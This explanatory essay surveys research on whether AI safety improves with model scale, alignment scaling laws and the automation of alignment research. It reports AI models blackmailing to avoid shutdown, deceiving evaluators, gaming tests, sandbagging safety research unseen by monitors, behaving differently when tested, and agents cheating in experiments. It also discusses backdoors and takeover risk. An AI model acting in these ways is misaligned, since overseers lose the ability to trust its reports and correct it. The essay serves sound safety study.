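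More recently, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of its benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model whether the record of an AI agent's actions is unsafe. The usual R-Judge score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records that models correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 also has a more basic flaw here, because a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five real models that can tell the difference.

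### Whether scale caused the correlation

A commenter on the forum post objected that such correlations may only describe the history of AI. More capable models tend to be newer, and developers may have given them more safety training. A benchmark would then correlate with capability even if scale had done nothing to improve safety. The commenter added that if developers start removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the weapons benchmarks will correlate positively with capability too.

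One of Ren's co-authors accepted that the correlations do not prove causation and might not hold for stronger models or new safety techniques, but defended them as a practical starting point. The co-author recommended calculating them within a group of models trained by similar methods, or even within a single model family.

*Safetywashing* partly answers the objection by including base models, which had not gone through the post-training in which developers do most of their safety work. Their correlation was 70% for TruthfulQA and −66% for sycophancy, not far from the chat models' figures, so later safety training can't be the whole explanation for these two benchmarks. But the base models also differed in their training data, so size may not be the explanation either.

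Some recent models can now be compared with others in the same family. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, rates both capability and the avoidance of harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on both, by 0.61 points on capability and 0.11 on avoiding harm. In these families, the more capable models were little or no safer on this test.

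Studies of whether models choose harmful actions also give little support to waiting for scale to solve safety problems. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of chatbots by users' votes. Wang and colleagues gave 21 models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information. Models with higher scores on knowledge tests tended to avoid these actions less often, with a correlation of −0.44.

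Small samples can easily produce a false pattern. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, those that resisted harmful tasks seemed worse at recognizing harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between MMLU and recognizing harmless records fell from 0.85 among the first nine models to 0.16 as more were tested.

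Forecasting a whole category such as "honesty" from one test is also risky. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label rank models similarly, while safety tests with the same label often don't. The safety tests aren't necessarily bad, since honesty, for example, may cover several unrelated tendencies. A forecast therefore has to name the behavior and the test.

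### How the cost of a fix grows with size

Scale may fail to remove a problem and still make it cheaper to fix. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Jeremy Canale proposes to measure this with the alignment burden, the effort needed to bring a model of a given size to a fixed safety target. The hypothesis is that, for each problem and each method of fixing it, the burden follows a power law:

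$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the effort a fix requires is $aN^\alpha$, where $N$ is the size of the model, $a$ is a constant and $\alpha$ determines how fast the effort grows. With $\alpha = 0.60$, a model ten times as large needs $10^{0.60}$, or about four, times the effort. If the developer's budget also grows tenfold, the fix takes up a share of it only about 40% as large as before. With $\alpha$ above 1, the fix takes up a growing share of any budget that grows in proportion to model size, and eventually exceeds it.

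Canale's first estimate uses another team's data on adversarially trained text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The burden was the compute needed to limit attacks on a spam classifier to a 10% success rate without much loss of ordinary accuracy. It grew with an exponent of 0.60, but its share of pretraining compute fell from about 0.3% for the smallest classifier to 0.03% for the largest.

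Canale then ran new experiments on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. At every size, Canale froze the pretrained model and trained a small set of added parameters on corrective examples until the model met the target. The table shows the results, with intervals adjusted for the number of analyses in each study.

| Problem | Target | Exponent | Interval | Effort for a model ten times as large |
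|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam classifier | at most 10% succeed | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | 4.0× |
| False answers on TruthfulQA | at most 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9× |
| Risky stated dispositions | at most 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0× |
| Sycophancy | agrees with the user at most 55% of the time | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 7.8× |

"Stated dispositions" are answers to questions about topics such as seeking power or accepting correction. For sycophancy, the interval includes values on both sides of 1, so the experiment does not determine whether the fix's relative resource requirements fall or rise. Two more runs on the largest model lowered the estimate to 0.83, but the direction is still undetermined.

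The truthfulness result is less encouraging than it looks, since larger models needed less correction largely because they gave fewer false answers to begin with. Before any correction, the rate of false answers fell from 53% in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, already close to the 10% target. When Canale instead measured the effort needed to halve each model's own error rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.00.

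Fits on small models can also systematically underestimate the burden at larger sizes, as Canale proves for any burden that is a sum of power laws with different exponents. Suppose a common kind of failure takes $N^{0.5}$ units of effort to fix in a model of size $N$, and a rarer kind takes $0.01N^{1.2}$. Between $N = 1$ and $N = 100$, the total grows from about 1 to 12.5, which looks like an exponent of 0.55. Extending that curve to $N = 10{,}000$ gives about 155 units, but the true total is 731 because the rarer failure now accounts for most of the effort. The Qwen2.5 data show some sign of this. For dispositions, leaving out models below 3 billion parameters raised the exponent from 0.48 to 0.71, and near the largest size the burden was growing roughly in proportion to model size.

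Another experiment tested a planted backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them removed the behavior at every model size tested. Without the trigger, the behavior survived 4,096 examples in four of five models. An exponent therefore can't help developers with a failure they have not found, and Canale's measure leaves out the work of finding failures.

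The results on false answers and dispositions held up in a second model family, Qwen3, though the one on dispositions depended on the smallest model. All the tests used fairly small open models and one method of correction per problem, and the Qwen tests offered only two answers to each question. An exponent depends on the method as much as on the problem. When the classifiers trained against a weaker attack, none reached the target with any amount of training measured. Canale makes no claim about which exponents apply to leading models.

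### When a trend turns around

Extending a trend is the oldest of the three methods, and the Inverse Scaling Prize showed how it can fail. Ian McKenzie and colleagues started this contest in 2022 and invited people to submit tasks on which larger language models did worse. Eleven tasks won prizes.

In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the task is to judge whether someone made a good decision. A man might take a bet with a 90% chance of losing $500 and a 10% chance of winning $10, and happen to win. The bet was still foolish. But in all the solved examples in the prompt, good decisions had turned out well and bad ones badly. Larger models were better at picking up this accidental pattern, so they judged the decision by its outcome.

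Jason Wei and colleagues at Google then tried the 11 winning tasks on models trained with about five times as much compute as the contest had used. Performance kept getting worse on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then rose, a U-shaped curve. GPT-4 later did almost perfectly on Hindsight Neglect. A forecaster who had extended the original curves would have been wrong about whether scale helps or hurts on most of the tasks.

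A flat line can mislead as well. In 2022, Wei and others listed "emergent" abilities, which were absent in smaller models and appeared in larger ones, apparently without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and an answer has $L$ tokens, then the chance that the whole answer is right is roughly

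$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^L$$

For a ten-token answer, raising per-token accuracy $p$ from 80% to 90% raises the share of perfect answers from 11% to 35%, and raising it to 99% brings the share to 90%. Per-token accuracy improves steadily while the share of perfect answers seems to jump. This helps forecasters who can find the smooth measure in advance. The jump is still real for users, who need the whole answer to be right.

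OpenAI used a smooth measure to predict GPT-4's performance on some programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, but such success is not typical. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reviewed existing data on how task performance changes with scale and found predictable trends in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the setup could completely change the trend. Short extrapolations work better. For example, the 2026 study of reinforcement learning reliably predicted mathematics results up to twice the compute.

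### When the speed changes

A forecast can correctly identify a safety problem that scale will solve and still get the date wrong. Cotra and Denain analyzed OpenAI's pretraining loss, a measure of error, for METR. Suppose a safety property will appear once that loss has fallen by another 0.1. This would take about four and a half years at the 2022 to 2025 rate, but less than eight months at the rate since early 2026, which is about seven times as fast.

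The size of the change is uncertain. METR estimates it at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the figures may not account for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens, and that the code sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, but thezvi doubts this.

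The new rate may also be temporary. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. That would fit with how little the loss changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If gw is right, the recent slope mostly reflects catching up, and extending it for several years would be as mistaken as extending the old one. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling in earlier years.

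Two indexes that combine many capability tests, one from METR and one from Epoch AI, show no matching break in 2026. Researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer, which can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. An earlier pair of models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, fits this idea. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that they had similar pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

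Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether a safety property depends more on pretraining or on later training. Calibration arises in pretraining and might follow the pretraining loss, whereas a tendency to cheat depends heavily on later training, which that loss doesn't measure.

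### Scoring the sycophancy forecast

In August 2024, Ren's group predicted in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* that stronger models would eventually become less sycophantic. The correlation for sycophancy was then −67%, but truthfulness had seemed less correlated with scale among weaker models than it was by 2024. "A reasonable prediction is that we will observe the same for sycophancy," they wrote. Evidence can now begin to test this forecast, though they gave no date, probability or threshold.

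Base models have not followed the forecast on tests in which a user states an opinion before asking a question. In Canale's experiments on Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released a month after the forecast, agreement with the user rose from 61% in the smallest base model to 96% in the largest. The increase came mostly from political questions.

The evidence from chat models seems more favorable to the forecast. Larger chat models were less sycophantic in the studies by De Marez's and Hong's teams, although the post-trained models that Yao's team tested often gave in when users objected.

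The forecast is therefore unconfirmed, with some support from chat models and evidence against it from base models. None of these studies repeats the original calculation, which would require the same sycophancy benchmark and a broad set of newer chat models. Even a positive correlation would not show why sycophancy had fallen. Since GPT-4o's problems with sycophancy in 2025, developers have had good reason to train against flattery directly. As the reader's objection to the 2024 correlations implies, newer models could be both more capable and less sycophantic without scale having solved the problem.

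## Choosing safety research when models keep improving

A safety project can lose its value because the problem disappears as models improve, or because the problem remains but the solution stops working on newer models. Advice on choosing projects tends to address one of these risks at a time. The choice also depends on how much of the research AI systems will soon do themselves, because people should concentrate on the parts those systems do badly.

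### Problems that scale will not solve

Ren and colleagues apply Sutton's lesson to the choice of problems. If scores on a good safety benchmark rise with general capability, they advise safety researchers to leave that problem to the people who make models more capable, and to work on problems that will remain as models improve. One reason, according to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, is that safety researchers may have only a small compute budget once AI speeds up its own development, and shouldn't use it on goals that amount to making models smarter.

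The group also wants researchers to move problems from the second category to the first. It recommends judging a safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale. Once developers widely use such a technique, larger models become safer without further research, and the researchers can work on other problems. Ideally, a single training recipe would make every safety property improve with scale. Anthropic's early training for helpful, honest and harmless answers did this for truthfulness, at least among the largest versions of its model.

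The same case shows a limit of the advice. A low or negative correlation with capability suggests that a problem needs attention, but it doesn't show how hard the problem will be to solve. In 2021, measurements correctly showed that scale alone was making answers on TruthfulQA less true, so the problem deserved targeted work. A fairly small amount of training then reduced the problem a lot, while thousands of papers on adversarial images have brought slow progress.

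Ren and colleagues also warn funders that research often counts as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, or because the label helps with grant applications. They want new safety benchmarks to report their correlation with capabilities and to isolate the property of interest. For example, a test that measures only honesty could replace a truthfulness test that mixes knowledge, honesty and calibration. Researchers could instead agree to compare methods on the same model, but Ren and colleagues note that later researchers have tended to ignore such rules.

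### Why a problem that scale will solve may still deserve work

A problem that later models will solve can still harm people in the meantime. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, and a less sycophantic model in 2027 would not have helped them. A fix that takes little work can therefore be worth more for such a problem than a small contribution to a permanent one.

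Some problems also shrink only because people work on them. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, recalls being nervous in early 2025 about the first models with heavy reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed programming tests, and most such models would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then made training examples, reinforcement learning tasks and reward-model data to counter this kind of misconduct. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onward, the rate of misconduct in the company's tests was essentially zero.

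The later, more capable models behaved better, but they might well not have if Anthropic had relied on scale and skipped the safety work. Someone who compared only capability and safety across these models could therefore credit scale for improvements that may have depended on that work.

A model can also score well while the problem remains unsolved. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, said in his November 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto that models can notice when they are being tested and already adjust their behavior (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, misbehaved more when researchers made it less aware of being tested.

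Leike thinks the effect is fairly small, at least for Anthropic's models. The company found and removed a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and the final model was both less aware and less misaligned. This is reassuring about one model from 2025, but it doesn't settle the question for later models, which may be better at recognizing tests.

### Solutions that keep up with models

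Another corollary of Sutton's lesson concerns solutions, which should get better as compute grows. Several research groups aim for this:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues propose an AI that weighs competing explanations of what it observes. With more compute, its predictions should converge on the correct ones, so it could help to monitor other AI systems.
- The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, is looking for an algorithm that explains a model's behavior piece by piece. The algorithm would have a compute budget and a measure of which parts matter most to explain.
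- Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute works on scalable oversight, which helps people supervise systems that they could not check alone. He suggests using theory to establish what a method would do with enough compute, and experiments to find out whether real training meets the theory's conditions.

Developers can't work out how much compute a method needs from a guarantee that it works with unlimited compute. Adversarial training improves with compute, but may need more than a decade of growth in compute to match people on thumbnail-sized pictures. The system being supervised also improves. Longer written reasoning made models easier to monitor at first, but more capable models can now leave out more of their steps. A method therefore has to improve at least as fast as the problem grows, and Canale's exponents are meant to measure whether it does.

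Methods that work on weak models may fail on stronger ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a clear example. The researchers had a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI smarter than themselves. They measured the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

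The ceiling is the score the strong model could reach with ideal training. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered three quarters of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on small open models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 0.97. Their best method also recovered 0.94 on new mathematics tasks and 0.47 on programming. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

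This was a single trial of one method, and Anthropic suspects a simple scoring procedure was partly responsible. But it also says its agents tend to exploit features of the models and data they are given. The score of 0.97 would have been a poor guide to the method's value for the models people use.

### A formula for comparing projects

The two risks and the benefit in the meantime fit into a rough formula:

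$$\text{value} = P(\text{problem persists}) \times P(\text{technique carries over}) \times \text{benefit} + \text{interim benefit}$$

A problem persists if later models would still have it even if nobody did the project. A technique carries over if it works on those models. The benefit is what the technique would be worth if the problem persists and the technique carries over, and the interim benefit is how much it helps people before those models arrive.

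Suppose project A fixes a fault in current chatbots that scale will probably remove. Project B addresses a problem that scale probably won't remove, but the project helps nobody today. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Project | Problem persists | Technique carries over | Benefit | Interim benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
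| A, less durable | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 2.4 |
| B, less durable | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 1.6 |

If both projects' techniques have the same chance $q$ of carrying over, A is worth $2q + 2$ and B is worth $8q$, so B is better only when $q$ is above one third. Lowering $q$ from 0.5 to 0.2 therefore changes the better choice from B to A, even though B's problem is just as likely to persist as before.

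Durability can therefore matter as much as persistence. In the last row, if B's problem were certain to persist, the value would rise only from 1.6 to 2, whereas raising the chance that the technique carries over from 0.2 to 0.5 would increase the value to 4. The researchers on project B might do better to test their technique on models of several sizes than to gather more evidence that the problem will last.

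The result also depends on the stakes. If the benefit is 100 instead of 10, B scores higher even with the less durable technique, 16 to 6. People who think a project could help prevent a catastrophe will therefore give little weight to interim benefits, and they can't use the formula to check whether their estimate of the stakes is reasonable.

### What AI researchers can already do

A project is worth less if someone else would soon find the same technique, and that someone may increasingly be an AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known faults in small open models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and receive scores on three to five benchmarks.

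The agents never saw the test questions and did not know about an additional benchmark that the researchers kept for a final check. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model. The evaluator disqualified methods that significantly reduced general ability.

For each benchmark $b$, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original score $s_b^0$ and a perfect score of 1 the method had closed. They combined the $k$ benchmarks with a geometric mean:

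$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{k} \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0}\right)^{1/k}$$

A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%. This scoring rewards methods that help on every test. The table shows the best result for each fault and the size of the larger model on which the researchers then tested a leading method.

| Fault | Gap closed (%) | Larger model |
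|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96 | 2× |
| Deception | 82 | 4.5× |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79 | 2× |
| Giving in to jailbreaks | 67 | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 60 | 2× |
| Privacy violations | 57 | 3.7× |
| Seeking power | 41 | 4.7× |
| Unsupported claims | 40 | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39 | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 26 | 2× |

The methods also helped on the additional benchmarks and larger models, so they carried over better than the technique from April. The range of model sizes is still narrow, since the largest model in the table has 14 billion parameters.

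For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Six proposed methods for deception, which closed 20% of the gap on average. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents made 44 to 221 attempts per fault. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the researchers received $150.

The agents mostly refined published methods. According to Anthropic, 98% of their proposals on sycophancy used one known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The automated research thus drew much of its material from earlier targeted research.

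Anthropic also tried this on a leading model. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap with just over 2,000 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. The tests covered only the same ten faults, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

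If agents can do this work, the benefit in the formula should shrink. If there is a 50% chance that they would find the same technique in time anyway, the expected benefit falls from 10 to 5. When each technique has a 50% chance of carrying over, A is worth 2.5 and B is worth 2. The persistence of a problem is a weaker reason for a person to work on it if an agent could solve it in two days.

### Research that is hard to check

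In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that developers should first aim for an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence directly, and it could then do much of the remaining work. Developers would still need to be able to judge that work.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. Research is easiest to check when its goal is to improve a clear number, as in much capabilities research. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments and proofs provide good tests. Conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasts about the distant future, has neither, so people can judge it only by thinking about whether it is right. Carlsmith wants to automate experimental alignment research first and use it to develop better ways of judging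 the rest. Even then, the AI could sabotage the work, or developers could leave too little time, money or compute for it.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the plan to automate alignment research could fail even without sabotage. Someone eventually has to combine many results into an estimate of whether the next model is safe, and no experiment can directly check that estimate without risking the harm it is meant to prevent.

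The results may also share a flaw. Suppose each of three tests has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. All three will miss it 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but could miss it 10% of the time if they share one blind spot. Human researchers face this problem too, but copies of one AI model share their training and parameters, so their mistakes are likely to be more alike.

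Training on human approval favors mistakes that reviewers don't notice, which makes the remaining errors harder to find. Some mistakes will also be unlike those people make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model what the test is for. Omissions are especially hard to check for. A person can look into a gap that an AI points out in an analysis, but can't easily confirm an AI's report that nothing is missing.

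Experiments at Anthropic give some support to these worries. In the April study, one agent skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. The researchers caught both. In August, a monitor found cheating in 2.4% of about 1,600 transcripts, but the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, so it could have had the same blind spots as the agents. A more direct reason for concern is OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on safety research and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

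Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that existing benchmarks could measure, so their results provide little evidence about automating research that lacks such a measure.

### What people should do first

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (March 2026), Africa advised funders to stop paying mainly for people who carry out well-specified experiments, since AI would soon do nearly all of that work. The harder task is to turn a vague worry into a precise question. "Deceptive alignment", for example, needs a definition clear enough that a test could show whether a model has it. Africa expected AI to help with such work but not to replace human judgment within 18 months, and noted that evidence on this was thin.

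The August study fits the first part of this advice. It seems to go against the second, because giving the agents a human researcher's idea as a starting point did not improve their results. But people had already done the work that Africa considers scarce by choosing and defining the ten faults and checking the benchmarks before the agents began.

Some automation is useful even if AI can't choose good research questions. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues that many procedures designed by people are ready to be automated now, but expresses much more skepticism that current AI can do the whole research process.

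Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, supports automating safety research but doesn't want people to postpone the hardest problems. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he argues that people will probably still do much of the work when those problems arrive. Developers may need to solve some of them to make the automated researcher trustworthy. People who have never worked on a problem will be poor judges of an AI's attempts at it, and there may not be enough time if developers leave everything until the end.

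One of his proposals addresses durability. Researchers can build a model organism, which is a model with a deliberately hidden fault, and test whether a method detects or removes the fault. Because they know what the fault is, they can study problems that would be hard to recognize in an ordinary model. The result still has to carry over to faults that arise on their own.

Hubinger also favors interpretability, because a more capable model may behave better during a test without being better at suppressing internal signs that it suspects a test. If so, methods that examine a model's internal activity may stay useful for longer than methods that evaluate its behavior. This is a reason to try them, though today's tools are not reliable enough to depend on.

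### How much work is left?

Researchers disagree about whether the hardest alignment problems will ever arise. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. A month later, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment.

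In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, Garriga-Alonso says he is fairly, but not fully, convinced that current tools will be enough to align models. Pretraining teaches models what people consider good, and he thinks later training easily pushes them toward it. In one experiment, training against a lie detector reduced lies from 25% to 5%. Reward hacking had also been rarer than he expected. He would rather people work on animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds, or preventing one person from seizing permanent power.

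Adrià Garriga-Alonso also thinks developers can learn from failures, as engineers do when a bridge falls, because no single new model will suddenly be able to take over. His page at MATS, a mentoring program, calls alignment solved for current kinds of model but says researchers must anticipate the problems of future ones. He has credited Anthropic's alignment researchers with much of the progress, and thinks the field would be in terrible shape if everyone quit.

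Part of his case has since weakened. He argued that models were not clever enough to hide a plan in their written reasoning, and that nobody had seen them plan a takeover there. This was good evidence as long as models had to write out difficult thoughts. Newer models can reason more without writing it out, so the absence of such plans is less informative.

Hubinger agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned, but thinks the main reasons for worry remain untested. About two years before his post, he had estimated a 5–10% chance that scaling pretraining alone would produce catastrophic misalignment. He has since lowered this to 1–5%, because pretraining continued to scale without that result. He had put the risk from training AI to pursue goals over long periods at 20–25%. Such training, for instance to run a company, may reward gaining money and power, and a model with its own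 goals could then behave well just to avoid correction. Developers had done little of this training, so he considered models' good behavior so far weak evidence about its risk.

Leike is more optimistic, but also says that developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what models produce. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve supervision of difficult tasks without clear answers, and made little progress. He thinks a trustworthy AI as good as people at alignment research would be enough to solve the rest, and that such a system is close.

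Christiano is far more worried. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), he warned in Toronto of a high risk that AI systems will take control from people within three years, and put that risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimated the risk over the next year at around 10%. He expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. The remaining hope is that AI systems find a solution while they are rapidly improving. He wants the leading companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

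These numbers are personal judgments about different outcomes, so they can't be compared directly. Dalrymple's is about extinction, while Christiano's is about AI systems taking control, which he thinks many people might not survive. Most of the optimistic statements also date from around the start of 2026, and Christiano spoke after what he called an extremely alarming few months.

The views favor different projects. Someone who agrees with Garriga-Alonso will think most alignment problems are unlikely to persist. Hubinger's argument makes the chance that results carry over to other models more important, because the models researchers can check may differ from those that matter most. If Christiano is right about timing, a project that needs five years may finish too late, and work that developers or automated researchers can use within months becomes more valuable.

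### Questions to ask of a proposal

A researcher or funder who cannot settle these disagreements can still ask:

1. Does the problem shrink, grow or stay the same as models improve? On which models did anyone measure this, and with which test?
2. If it is shrinking, is someone working to reduce it? Would the trend continue if they stopped?
3. Who could suffer harm before scale solves the problem, and could a modest fix help them sooner?
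4. Could a model get a good score by recognizing the test, or by knowing the right answer without acting on it?
5. Has the technique worked on several sizes and families of model, including one that played no part in its development? Does its cost grow more slowly than developers' budgets?
6. Could AI agents do most of the project in a few days? If so, can the proposal pay people to define the problem and check the results?
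7. When would the results be ready, and who would use them?
8. If a general model made the technique unnecessary next year, would the project leave behind a dataset, a way of measuring the problem or a clearer idea of what the problem is?
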